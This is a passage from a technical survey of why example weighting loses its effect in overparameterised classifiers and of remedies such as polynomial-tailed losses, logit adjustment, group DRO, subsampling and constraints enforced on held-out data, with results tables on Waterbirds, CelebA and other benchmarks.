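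Theorem 4 extends this to very wide networks. As a fully connected network gets wider, its parameters move less to fit the data, and a linear function of their change approximates its output more closely. The span argument then applies to this linear approximation. If a network of width d is trained from the same initial parameters with and without weights on the training examples, the outputs of the two trained versions at any test input differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/4). The theorem assumes that the loss is squared error, the step size is small and the example weights converge to positive values.

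Squared error reaches its minimum at finite parameter values, so the parameters converge, but under logistic loss they keep growing, so the results for linear models concern their direction. Theorem 7 assumes that no weight fades to zero, that the training loss goes to zero and that the direction converges, and shows that the limit is then the max-margin direction. Theorem 8 shows that the last two conditions hold if the weights converge to positive values. These values must be positive because a weight of zero removes an example, and removing one of the examples nearest the boundary can change the max-margin classifier.

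### Where the theory stops

No version of Theorem 4 covers wide networks trained with unregularised logistic loss. The linear approximation holds only while the parameters stay near their starting values, and under logistic loss the parameters grow without limit. The evidence that weights lose their effect under this most common way of training a classifier therefore comes from experiments and from the weaker margin result of Xu and colleagues.

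The wide-network theory also leaves out the learning of new features during training, which is much of what makes deep networks useful. In the linear approximation, the random starting point fixes the features, and training changes only how they are combined. In practical networks, weights could affect which features the network learns before it fits all its data, and Theorem 4 cannot rule this out. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they attribute to Chizat and colleagues (2019), but argue that linearised networks have still given useful insight into ordinary ones.

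The assumption of unlimited training time is at least as important. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps the loss falls as 1/t, while the gap to the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t on almost all datasets. Increasing training from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the gap. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its training error fell only from 0.07% at epoch 400 to zero at epoch 2,000, but the norm of its last layer grew from 20.3 to 25.9, so the solution was still changing. Practitioners who stop early or regularise strongly never reach the limit, although Zhai and colleagues prove that mild regularisation, which still allows a near-perfect fit, changes little (Theorems 6 and 9).

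The assumption of plain gradient descent seems to matter least. Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter, did not reach the max-margin classifier in a small example by Soudry and colleagues. Yet Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights faded under Adam as well. Both results can hold because Adam may have a different implicit bias that also does not depend on the weights. The evidence for Adam is thin, though, because Byrd and Lipton did not report how much their results varied across repeated runs.

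### Losses with a polynomial tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail is the real culprit, not the size of the model. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly at large margins:

ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − (β − 1))^α for m ≥ β.

Below β the loss can be any decreasing function that joins this curve smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. With β = 1 and α = 1, it is the 1/margin loss of the two-point example. They prove that gradient descent on a separable dataset now converges to the direction that minimises

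Σ wᵢ / (margin of example i)^α

among all parameter vectors of length 1 that separate the data. The weights remain in this expression, so they affect the boundary however long training lasts.

Importance weights may not be the best weights for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse a dataset with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, with far more dimensions than examples. The training set has τ examples of the larger class for each one of the smaller, while the test set has equal proportions of both. Importance weighting therefore gives each example of the smaller class τ times the weight of an example of the larger class, but with α = 1 their guarantee requires about τ³ times the weight. If the imbalance is 10 to 1, the required ratio is about 1,000 instead of 10.

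The two-point example helps explain the cube. The earlier figure of −0.82 was the best boundary for a fixed θ. If gradient descent trains θ and b together, the boundary settles at −0.65. The positive point's margin is then 4.6 times the negative point's, and 4.6 is the cube root of the weight of 100. The same rule holds approximately in very high dimensions, where different examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so each example's influence on the final direction grows only as the cube root of its weight. A class with τ times fewer examples needs τ times the influence per example, so it needs a weight of τ³.

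With such weights, the test error in this setting goes to zero as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow, provided the class centres are far enough from the origin. By contrast, the max-margin classifier's test error is at least 1/8 with high probability if the imbalance is severe enough. This bound comes entirely from errors on the smaller class, which makes up half of the test set, so the classifier gets at least a quarter of that class wrong. Its direction depends mostly on the larger class and is poorly aligned with the centre of the smaller one.

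Wang and colleagues then trained networks on two datasets until the networks fitted all the training data. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was a 2% sample of CelebA in which the smallest group had 33 pictures. Both test sets were balanced. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs with α = 1.

| Dataset and weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
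| Cats and dogs, no weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Cats and dogs, importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Cats and dogs, importance weights to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| CelebA, no weights | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA, importance weights | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| CelebA, importance weights squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |

As the theory predicts, weights help with the polynomial-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. Without weights, however, the polynomial-tailed loss does worse than cross-entropy, so part of the improvement from weighting only makes up for this. With ordinary importance weights, it does no better on cats and dogs than unweighted cross-entropy. With the larger weights, it beats unweighted cross-entropy by 2.5 points on that dataset and by 3.1 on CelebA. On CelebA, weighted cross-entropy with early stopping does even better, at 84.9%.

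Restoring the influence of the weights solved only part of the problem. With tuned settings, the polynomial-tailed loss reached 53.3% worst-group accuracy on the CelebA sample, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy on a balanced subset of the training data reached 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

### Adding to the scores or multiplying them

Another approach keeps the exponential tail and changes the scores inside the loss. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a constant to each class's score during training ("logit" is another word for this score). A second method, the class-dependent temperature loss of Ye and colleagues (2020), multiplies the scores by a different factor for each class. The vector-scaling loss, which Kini and colleagues introduced in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under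 Overparameterization* (2021), does both. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) gives its form for two classes, which in terms of the margin m is

log(1 + e^(ι)·e^(−δm)),

where ι (iota) and δ (delta) depend on the example's class.

At large margins this loss is approximately e^(ι)·e^(−δm). The additive term ι acts as a weight of e^(ι), so its effect fades for the same reason as any other weight's. The multiplicative term δ changes how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. If δ is 0.1 for one class and 1 for the other, an example of the first class needs ten times the margin to reach the same exponent. In the two-point example, if the positive point has a factor of 0.1, the boundary converges to −0.82 as θ grows. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models, multiplicative adjustments lead to a cost-sensitive version of the max-margin classifier,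 which keeps the boundary farther from the smaller class.

Multiplicative adjustments have a drawback early in training. For a misclassified example the margin is negative, so a small δ reduces the loss instead of increasing it. The factor that helps a rare class once the model fits it therefore weakens the training signal for fitting it before then. For this reason, *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* warns that multiplicative terms may do harm when the imbalance is extreme. Additive terms do not have this problem, which is one reason to combine the two.

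The network results only partly match the theory. On the imbalanced cats-and-dogs data, Wang and colleagues measured 60.2% accuracy for the multiplicative adjustment alone, about the same as the 60.5% for unweighted cross-entropy. The additive adjustment alone reached 66.9%, although the theory predicts that its effect should fade. The vector-scaling loss scored 69.3%, ahead of the tuned polynomial-tailed loss at 67.3%, but this took a much wider search for good settings than the range Kini and colleagues had recommended, which gave only 58.6%.

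The strength of the additive adjustment may explain why it worked. Logit adjustment adds τ times the logarithm of each class's training share to its score, where τ is a tuning parameter that Wang and colleagues set to 3 after a search. With an imbalance of 10 to 1, this lowers the margins of the rare class by 6.9 inside the loss and raises those of the common class by 6.9. At large margins, this is equivalent to weighting the rare class a million times as heavily as the common class. The network had fitted its training data, but its margins were probably still too small to make a shift of that size negligible.

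### The price of larger margins for a small group

The earlier theorems do not apply to multiplicative adjustments, because these change which solution counts as a good fit. Changing the targets does the same for squared loss. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) study a linear model that must fit a larger target value for minority examples than for majority examples. They call the adjustments importance weights, but these rescale the targets rather than multiply the losses. Rescaling the targets changes the right-hand sides of the n equations in Zhai and colleagues' span argument, and therefore changes the solution.

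Their data have a core feature and a spurious feature, both buried in noise of d dimensions, where d is much larger than n. In the majority group the spurious feature agrees with the label, and in the minority group it points the other way. Suppose there are n₁ majority and n₂ minority examples, and the minority targets are g times as large. If the two features are equally strong, with combined strength S, each group's error is approximately exp(−C·k·S²/d) for some constant C, where

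k = n₁² / (n₁ + g²n₂) for the majority,
k = g²n₂² / (n₁ + g²n₂) for the minority.

A larger k means a lower error. Lai and Muthukumar prove upper and lower bounds of this form that match up to constants, so the formula describes the actual error and not just a worst case. Under their assumptions, the formula also applies to the cost-sensitive max-margin classifier that the vector-scaling loss leads to.

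With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, equal targets (g = 1) give a k of 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Setting g to 19, the ratio of the group sizes, gives both groups a k of 9.5. This helps the minority a great deal but lowers accuracy on the majority, and therefore average accuracy on data like the training set. A larger g would make the majority the worst group and could not raise the minority's k above 10, the number of minority examples.

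## Model size, regularisation and discarding data

A network with enough parameters can label a training photograph of a bird correctly by memorising irrelevant detail unique to that photograph, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind the bird. It need not learn anything about birds to do this, and the memorised detail does not help it label new photographs. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that large models predict the label from the background, which works for most of the training set, and memorise the minority-group examples for which it fails.

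### Why memorising the exceptions is the easier fit

A large model could also fit all its training data by relying mainly on the core feature. The argument for why it doesn't starts from the fact that the max-margin classifier is, up to scale, the smallest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Memorisation makes the parameters larger.

In a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. The model can therefore use the noise features to raise one example's margin without affecting the other examples. If each noise vector has length 1, raising one example's margin by r this way adds r² to the squared norm of the parameters.

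Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are exceptions. The spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1, and the core feature is the label plus normal noise with a variance of 1.

- If the model uses only the spurious feature, with a parameter of 1, the 950 majority examples have a margin of 1 and the exceptions have a margin of −1. Raising each exception by 2 adds 4, so the total is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.
- If the model uses only the core feature, noise leaves many examples in every group short of a margin of 1, and it has to memorise part of all of them. Even with the best parameter, about 0.7, the total is about 460.

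The spurious feature therefore gives the smaller solution. This calculation does not include the weights on the examples, so giving the exceptions more weight does not change the result once the model fits every example. Discarding majority examples does change it, because with only 50 of them left beside the 50 exceptions, the second total falls to about 47 while the first is still 201.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a result for the true max-margin classifier, which can mix both features. Its worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, the spurious feature has very little noise, and there are enough noise features. In a comparable setting without noise features, upweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4. Exceptions are much more common in Waterbirds, at 5%, and the evidence for such milder imbalances comes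 from experiments.

### Worst-group error and model size

In the simulation, 90% of the 3,000 training examples belonged to the majority groups. Each example had 100 core and 100 spurious measurements, and the core ones were much noisier. The model was logistic regression on random combinations of these measurements, and the number of combinations set its size. The groups were weighted equally. A model too small to fit all its training data had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%. In very large models, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower than that of the small models.

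Sagawa and colleagues then removed the suspected causes one at a time. When they replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, or made the groups equal in size, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size also did not raise worst-group error when the spurious measurements were less informative than the core ones. All three results fit the explanation, since each change reduces the benefit of relying on the spurious feature and memorising the rest.

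The same pattern appeared on real images. On CelebA, the narrowest upweighted network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group test error above 60%. For Waterbirds, the model was logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed network. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 17.7% on the training data and 26.6% on the test data. Models with zero training error had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%.

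When Sagawa and colleagues discarded data until every group was the size of the smallest, the trend reversed, and larger models had lower worst-group error on both datasets and in the simulation. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data, yet a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small upweighted network had almost the same average error, at 11.3%.

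The spurious feature is useful for prediction on data like the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, for high-dimensional regression, between reducing reliance on a spurious correlation and lowering test loss on the training distribution.

### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO, which adjusts the group weights during training, gives all groups the same weight at the start and then repeats three steps:

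1. Estimate each group's average loss under the current model.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ν·loss), where ν is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the loss with these weights.

In practice, each round uses one small batch of examples. If ν is 0.1 and two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, one round increases the ratio of their weights by about 11%. If the weights start equal, the ratio is 2.7 after 10 such rounds and 148 after 50. Because the weights depend on accumulated losses, one unlucky batch changes them little. An earlier version used only the group with the worst loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over T steps is within order 1/√T of the best possible. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the running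 time.

If the model can fit all the training data, the algorithm loses its influence on training. As all the losses approach zero, every multiplier approaches 1 and the weights stop changing.

### Strong regularisation and early stopping

In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the model from fitting all its data, either with a strong ℓ2 penalty or by stopping early. They raised the penalty coefficient from 0.0001, the standard value for their image network, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

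| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
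| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO did about as well as ERM on two of the datasets. On Waterbirds it did 17 points better, even though both models fitted every training image. The weights may have had some lasting effect there, or the two training runs may simply have differed.

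Regularisation helped only when combined with group DRO. A regularised model cannot fit every example, and under ERM it fits the rare ones poorly. Group DRO prevents this but lowers average test accuracy by up to about three points. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger ℓ2 penalty did not.

The table shows how to recognise memorisation from group accuracies. If a minority group's accuracy is near 100% in training and far lower on new data, the model has memorised much of that group. If both figures are low, as for ERM with a strong penalty, the model has sacrificed the group instead. Two further comparisons help:

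- The majority group with the same label is a useful control. If waterbirds on water do well on new data and waterbirds on land do not, the background is the likely reason. If both do badly, the model may just be overfitting in general.
- The comparison has to follow the same group in both sets, because the worst group in training may not be the worst group on new data. It also needs enough held-out examples. With 14 waterbirds on land, a single image changes the group's accuracy by seven points.

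Even the strongly regularised group DRO model somewhat overfitted the smallest group in Waterbirds, where training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before picking the highest, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuning constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the small group is more likely to be picked. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The same term would have no effect in ordinary ERM because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

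### How strong the regularisation has to be

Zhai and colleagues explain why the usual penalty was too weak. Their Theorem 6 covers very wide networks trained with squared error and a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values. If the final training loss is below ε, the network's output at any test input differs from that of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. This holds whether the example weights are fixed or change during training.

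Theorem 9 covers logistic loss and compares the regularised network with the max-margin classifier of the linearised network. If the training loss ends below ε, the two predict the same label at every test input where the max-margin classifier's score exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε). This threshold falls slowly as ε shrinks. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by only about a third, while the same reduction cuts the bound in Theorem 6 to a tenth.

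Zhai and colleagues illustrated the point by adding a penalty to their test on six handwritten digits. With a strength of 0.1, the training loss still fell to about zero, and ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a strength of 10, the loss stayed well above zero and the three methods reached different parameters. The test included no new images, so it does not show whether any of the three solutions was better. Similarly, the theorems show that a different outcome requires a higher training loss, but not that the outcome will be better.

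Training loss is a better check of fit than training accuracy, which can be misleading. On Waterbirds, the strongly regularised group DRO model still classified 99.1% of its training images correctly, but its loss was probably well above zero even on those images, because a strong penalty keeps the parameters, and therefore the margins, small.

The theorems describe the end of training, so they do not cover early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets reweighting methods beat ERM on some easy tasks. They also cite two large benchmark studies in which these methods did not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even with early stopping.

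### Repeating the minority or discarding the majority

There are three simple ways to balance groups. Upweighting multiplies the losses of rare examples, upsampling draws them more often, and subsampling discards examples from the larger groups. The first two are equivalent on average. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared upsampling and subsampling with ERM and group DRO, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Its last two columns are averages over the datasets, and the second-to-last shows how accuracy changed when the researchers allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping.

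| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | −9.4 points | 39 |
| Upsampling groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | −12.0 points | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | −1.5 points | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | −10.3 points | 39 |

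Upsampling and subsampling do about equally well with careful tuning, but upsampling depends on it more. Upsampling and group DRO reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then often got worse, while subsampling stayed fairly stable over long training. Group DRO's clear win on MultiNLI may be due to the weak spurious correlation in that dataset. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic when the correlation is weak, because removing it does not help enough to make up for the lost data.

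Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for upsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. These drops are larger than most differences between the methods, and they help explain why ERM does so much better here than in the 2019 experiments.

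Times per epoch exaggerate how much subsampling shortens training, because an epoch on a smaller dataset contains fewer examples. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model needed about 175 epochs, or about 39,000 image presentations if an epoch is one pass through the 224 remaining images. The best upsampled model needed three epochs, or about 14,000 presentations. On CelebA, subsampling did shorten training, with about 45,000 presentations compared with a million for upsampling.

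Idrissi and colleagues also point out that early-stopped upsampling resembles subsampling. Three epochs of upsampling on Waterbirds draw about 3,600 examples from each group. Because the draws are random, they miss roughly a third of the 3,498 landbirds on land, while each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 64 times. Longer training shows the model more of the landbirds but repeats the 56 waterbirds more often.

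### How less data can give a better boundary

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation for why subsampling works, based on extreme values. With a single feature, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest points. If the data are normally distributed, a larger sample contains more extreme points, so the larger class extends further towards the smaller one and shifts the boundary in that direction.

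For example, suppose the larger class has 10,000 points around −4 and the smaller class has 100 points around +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the most extreme point is 3.85 from the centre in the larger class and 2.51 in the smaller class. The boundary therefore lies at about 0.67, where it misclassifies 0.043% of the smaller class. Reducing the larger class to 100 points moves the boundary to about zero on average, and a boundary at zero misclassifies 0.003% of the smaller class.

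Subsampling has no such advantage for uniformly distributed data, which have a fixed limit that even a modest sample nearly reaches. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that subsampling can do slightly worse in this case. When the classes are equally large but contain groups of different sizes, the larger groups' extreme points tilt the decision boundary instead of shifting it, and the classifier starts to use the spurious feature.

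The errors in the example are tiny because the classes have to be far apart for such large samples to be separable. The mechanism alone therefore does not explain differences of tens of points in worst-group accuracy. To test their theory on real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained a linear layer on balanced data, using only the four main directions of variation in a network's features. Worst-group accuracy was 89% on Waterbirds, compared with 66% without balancing, and 83% on CelebA, compared with 40%. But they did not include a reweighted classifier, so the gains could come from balance itself. Hill and colleagues later found that, in last layers, training approaches the max-margin classifier extremely slowly and group balance explains most of the benefit.

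### Balancing classes without group labels

Group labels are often unavailable, but class labels always exist, so practitioners can still balance the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks for longer than usual to see the eventual effect of each kind of class balancing. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing.

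LaBonte and colleagues blame overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA. The training loss supports this explanation over failed optimisation. They trained the CelebA network to an average loss of about 0.001. Even if all of that loss came from the blond men, their average loss would be about 0.12, so the network had fitted the group on which it failed.

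Whether discarding is better depends on which class contains the small groups. In CelebA, the blond men are in the smaller class, so cutting the larger class keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, one small group, landbirds on water, is in the larger class. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 in this group, and worst-group accuracy falls. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against discarding by class, after it did worse than plain ERM on three of the four datasets.

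A compromise is to discard part of the larger class and then upsample the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy by discarding data to reduce the class ratio from 3.3:1 to 2:1 before upsampling. On CivilComments, they reached 77.6% with a ratio of 3:1. Both results were better than those of any single method, but on CelebA discarding alone was best, at 74.1%. On all three datasets, choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice as using worst-group accuracy.

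These experiments also qualify the earlier finding that larger models do worse, because the effect of size depended on the class balancing. With pretrained networks of 3 to 101 million parameters and a suitable kind of balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable kind, larger models did no better or did worse. Pretraining may make core features easier to use, so that memorising exceptions helps less.

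### Overfitting in the smaller class

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, describe precisely how memorisation affects a smaller class. They study a max-margin classifier on two classes, each normally distributed around its own centre, when the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in proportion. On new data, each class's scores follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. On training data, the classifier moves every score that would have fallen short of the margin exactly onto the margin, and the rest of each curve is unchanged.

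The average squared push over all training examples cannot exceed a limit proportional to d/n. The smaller class has few examples, so pushing them adds little to this average. The widest margin therefore comes from placing the boundary close to that class and pushing many of its examples across. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, the classifier pushed more than half of the minority's scores onto the margin. Lyu and colleagues found similar truncated curves for linear classifiers on gene-expression data and on features that pretrained networks computed from photographs and film reviews.

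Their remedy is to require a margin τ times as large for the smaller class. This moves the boundary without changing the classifier's direction, so adding a constant to the score after training gives the same result. For example, if the class centres have scores of −1 and 1 and the boundary has moved 0.8 from the middle towards the smaller class, the error rates are 42% for the smaller class and 4% for the larger. Moving the boundary back to the middle makes both 16%. The best τ is roughly 1/√π, where π is the smaller class's share of the data, or about 2.6 for a 15% minority.

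Lyu and colleagues study the case where the imbalance grows with the number of features. They prove that, when the class centres are a moderate distance apart, the unadjusted classifier misclassifies nearly all of the smaller class, while adjusting it with a suitable τ brings the error on both classes close to zero. If the centres are too close together, no τ does better than guessing.

However, moving the boundary cannot fix a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. A classifier that relies on the background mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds and landbirds on water for waterbirds. Adding a constant to its score would reduce errors on one of these groups but increase them on the other.

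## Constraints that hold on training data and fail on new data

A statistical constraint can directly target a classifier's reliance on the background. But training enforces the constraint only on the training examples, and a network that fits all those examples satisfies many constraints whatever features it relies on.

### Four constraints and their penalties

Y is the label, Ŷ is the predicted label and A is the attribute. An environment is a separately collected part of the data, such as the X-rays from one hospital.

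| Constraint | Condition | Does a perfect fit satisfy it on the training set? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Ŷ is wrong equally often for every value of A | Yes |
| Independence (demographic parity) | Ŷ is independent of A | Only if every value of A has the same mix of labels |
| Independence given the label (equalised odds) | Among examples with the same Y, Ŷ is independent of A | Yes |
| Invariance across environments | One classifier on top of the model's features is the best in every environment | Yes, if the loss is zero |

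Gradient descent cannot reduce an error rate directly, because the rate changes in jumps as the parameters change. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore penalises the difference between the two groups' average losses.

For the two independence constraints, a common penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let s and s′ be the model's outputs on two random examples from one group, and t and t′ its outputs on two from the other. Then

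MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2·E[k(s, t)],

where the kernel k measures similarity, for instance k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2). If both groups' outputs have the same distribution, outputs are as similar between groups as within them, and the MMD is zero. With the simpler kernel k(s, t) = s·t, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the groups' average outputs, the penalty in the earlier bird example. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use one MMD term to enforce independence and one term per label to enforce independence given the label.

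The penalty for invariance comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Finding the best classifier separately for every environment at every step would be expensive, so their practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Φ(x) is the model's output and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if multiplying all the outputs by a slightly different number would not lower the loss in that environment.

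Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is below 5, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. If labels and colours are coded as ±1 and the model outputs c times the colour, the derivative under squared loss is 2c(c − r), where r is the average product of colour and label. Since r is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, both derivatives are zero only when c = 0, which makes the output constant. For a model that uses the digit instead, r is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the constant output. IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM and a theoretical best of 75% for a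 model that ignores colour.

### What a perfect fit satisfies automatically

A model with zero training error has the same training error in every group. It also labels every waterbird in the training set as a waterbird on either background, so its predictions on the training set are independent of the background given the label. Both are true regardless of how the model recognises the birds.

The same happens with IRMv1. Under squared loss, the derivative in an environment with n examples is

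(2/n) Σ Φ(xᵢ)·(Φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

and every term is zero if each output equals its label. The loss is zero too, so the model minimises the whole objective for any λ, and a stronger penalty cannot rule it out. In Colored MNIST, such a model could use colour for most images and memorise the exceptions, so colour would decide its predictions on new images.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that, for any differentiable loss that cannot go below zero, a model with zero loss in every training environment solves both the original invariance problem and IRMv1, because no other classifier can do better in any of those environments. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but its IRMv1 penalty still approaches zero as margins become large. An example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the derivative, which is about −0.27 at a margin of 1 and −0.0005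 at a margin of 10.

A penalty can require a model's predictions to be independent of the background without conditioning on the label. A model that fits every Waterbirds training label still predicts waterbirds far more often on water than on land, so this penalty stays large. To reduce it, the model has to get some training labels wrong. The constraint may still fail on new data, because a large network can memorise which training images to mislabel.

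The effect of a penalty also depends on which output it is applied to. A network may give waterbirds on water an average score of 12 and waterbirds on land an average of 4. The predicted labels are then the same and the predicted probabilities are nearly the same, but the MMD between the scores is large. A penalty on the scores therefore still affects a network that classifies every training image correctly, although the network might also satisfy it by memorisation.

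### Too few examples to check a constraint

A small group gives an unreliable estimate of a model's error rate, even if the model was chosen without looking at the data. If the true error rate is 10%, the rate measured on 56 images has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 56), or about 4 percentage points. Suppose a constraint allows the error rates for waterbirds on land and on water to differ by at most 2 points. One more error among 56 images raises the measured rate by 1.8 points, so 56 images cannot show whether the model meets the limit.

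A standard error of 1 point would require about 900 images of waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on each background, so the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is still too large to verify a 2-point limit with confidence.

Penalties computed on small batches are even noisier. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds training images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average. About 22% of such batches contain none, which leaves the penalty conditioned on the label undefined for waterbirds.

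### Enforcing constraints on separate data

One remedy is to enforce the constraint on data not used to train the model. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, split the training data in half. On the first half, the algorithm minimises the loss plus a penalty for each constraint, weighted by a multiplier λ. On the second half, it raises λ for any constraint that the model violates. The second half can affect the model only through these few multipliers, so the model has little room to overfit to it.

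For an idealised version with m constraints and n examples in the second half, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the violations there differ from the true ones by less than

B·√((m·log(10B̃/ε) + log(2m/δ)) / (2n)).

Here B is the range of the constraint's per-example loss, B̃ is the largest absolute value of any of the losses, and ε measures how precisely the algorithm solves the problem. The bound does not include the number of model parameters. With one constraint, B = B̃ = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.07. But rare groups are still a problem because they make B large. If a group makes up 1.2% of the data, each of its errors has a weight of about 86 in the average that gives the group's error rate, so B is about 86 and the bound is far above 1.

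They compared this method with an ordinary one that used all the training data for both purposes. The table shows the worst constraint violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. A negative number means the model met every constraint with room to spare.

| Dataset | One dataset: training violation | One dataset: test violation | One dataset: test error | Two datasets: second-half violation | Two datasets: test violation | Two datasets: test error |
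|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.0 | 2.2 | 17.3% | 0.0 | −0.8 | 19.9% |
| Business matching | 2.6 | 7.3 | 22.2% | 4.0 | 7.2 | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.0 | 1.1 | 15.6% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | −0.5 | 3.8 | 35.3% | −0.3 | 0.4 | 37.8% |

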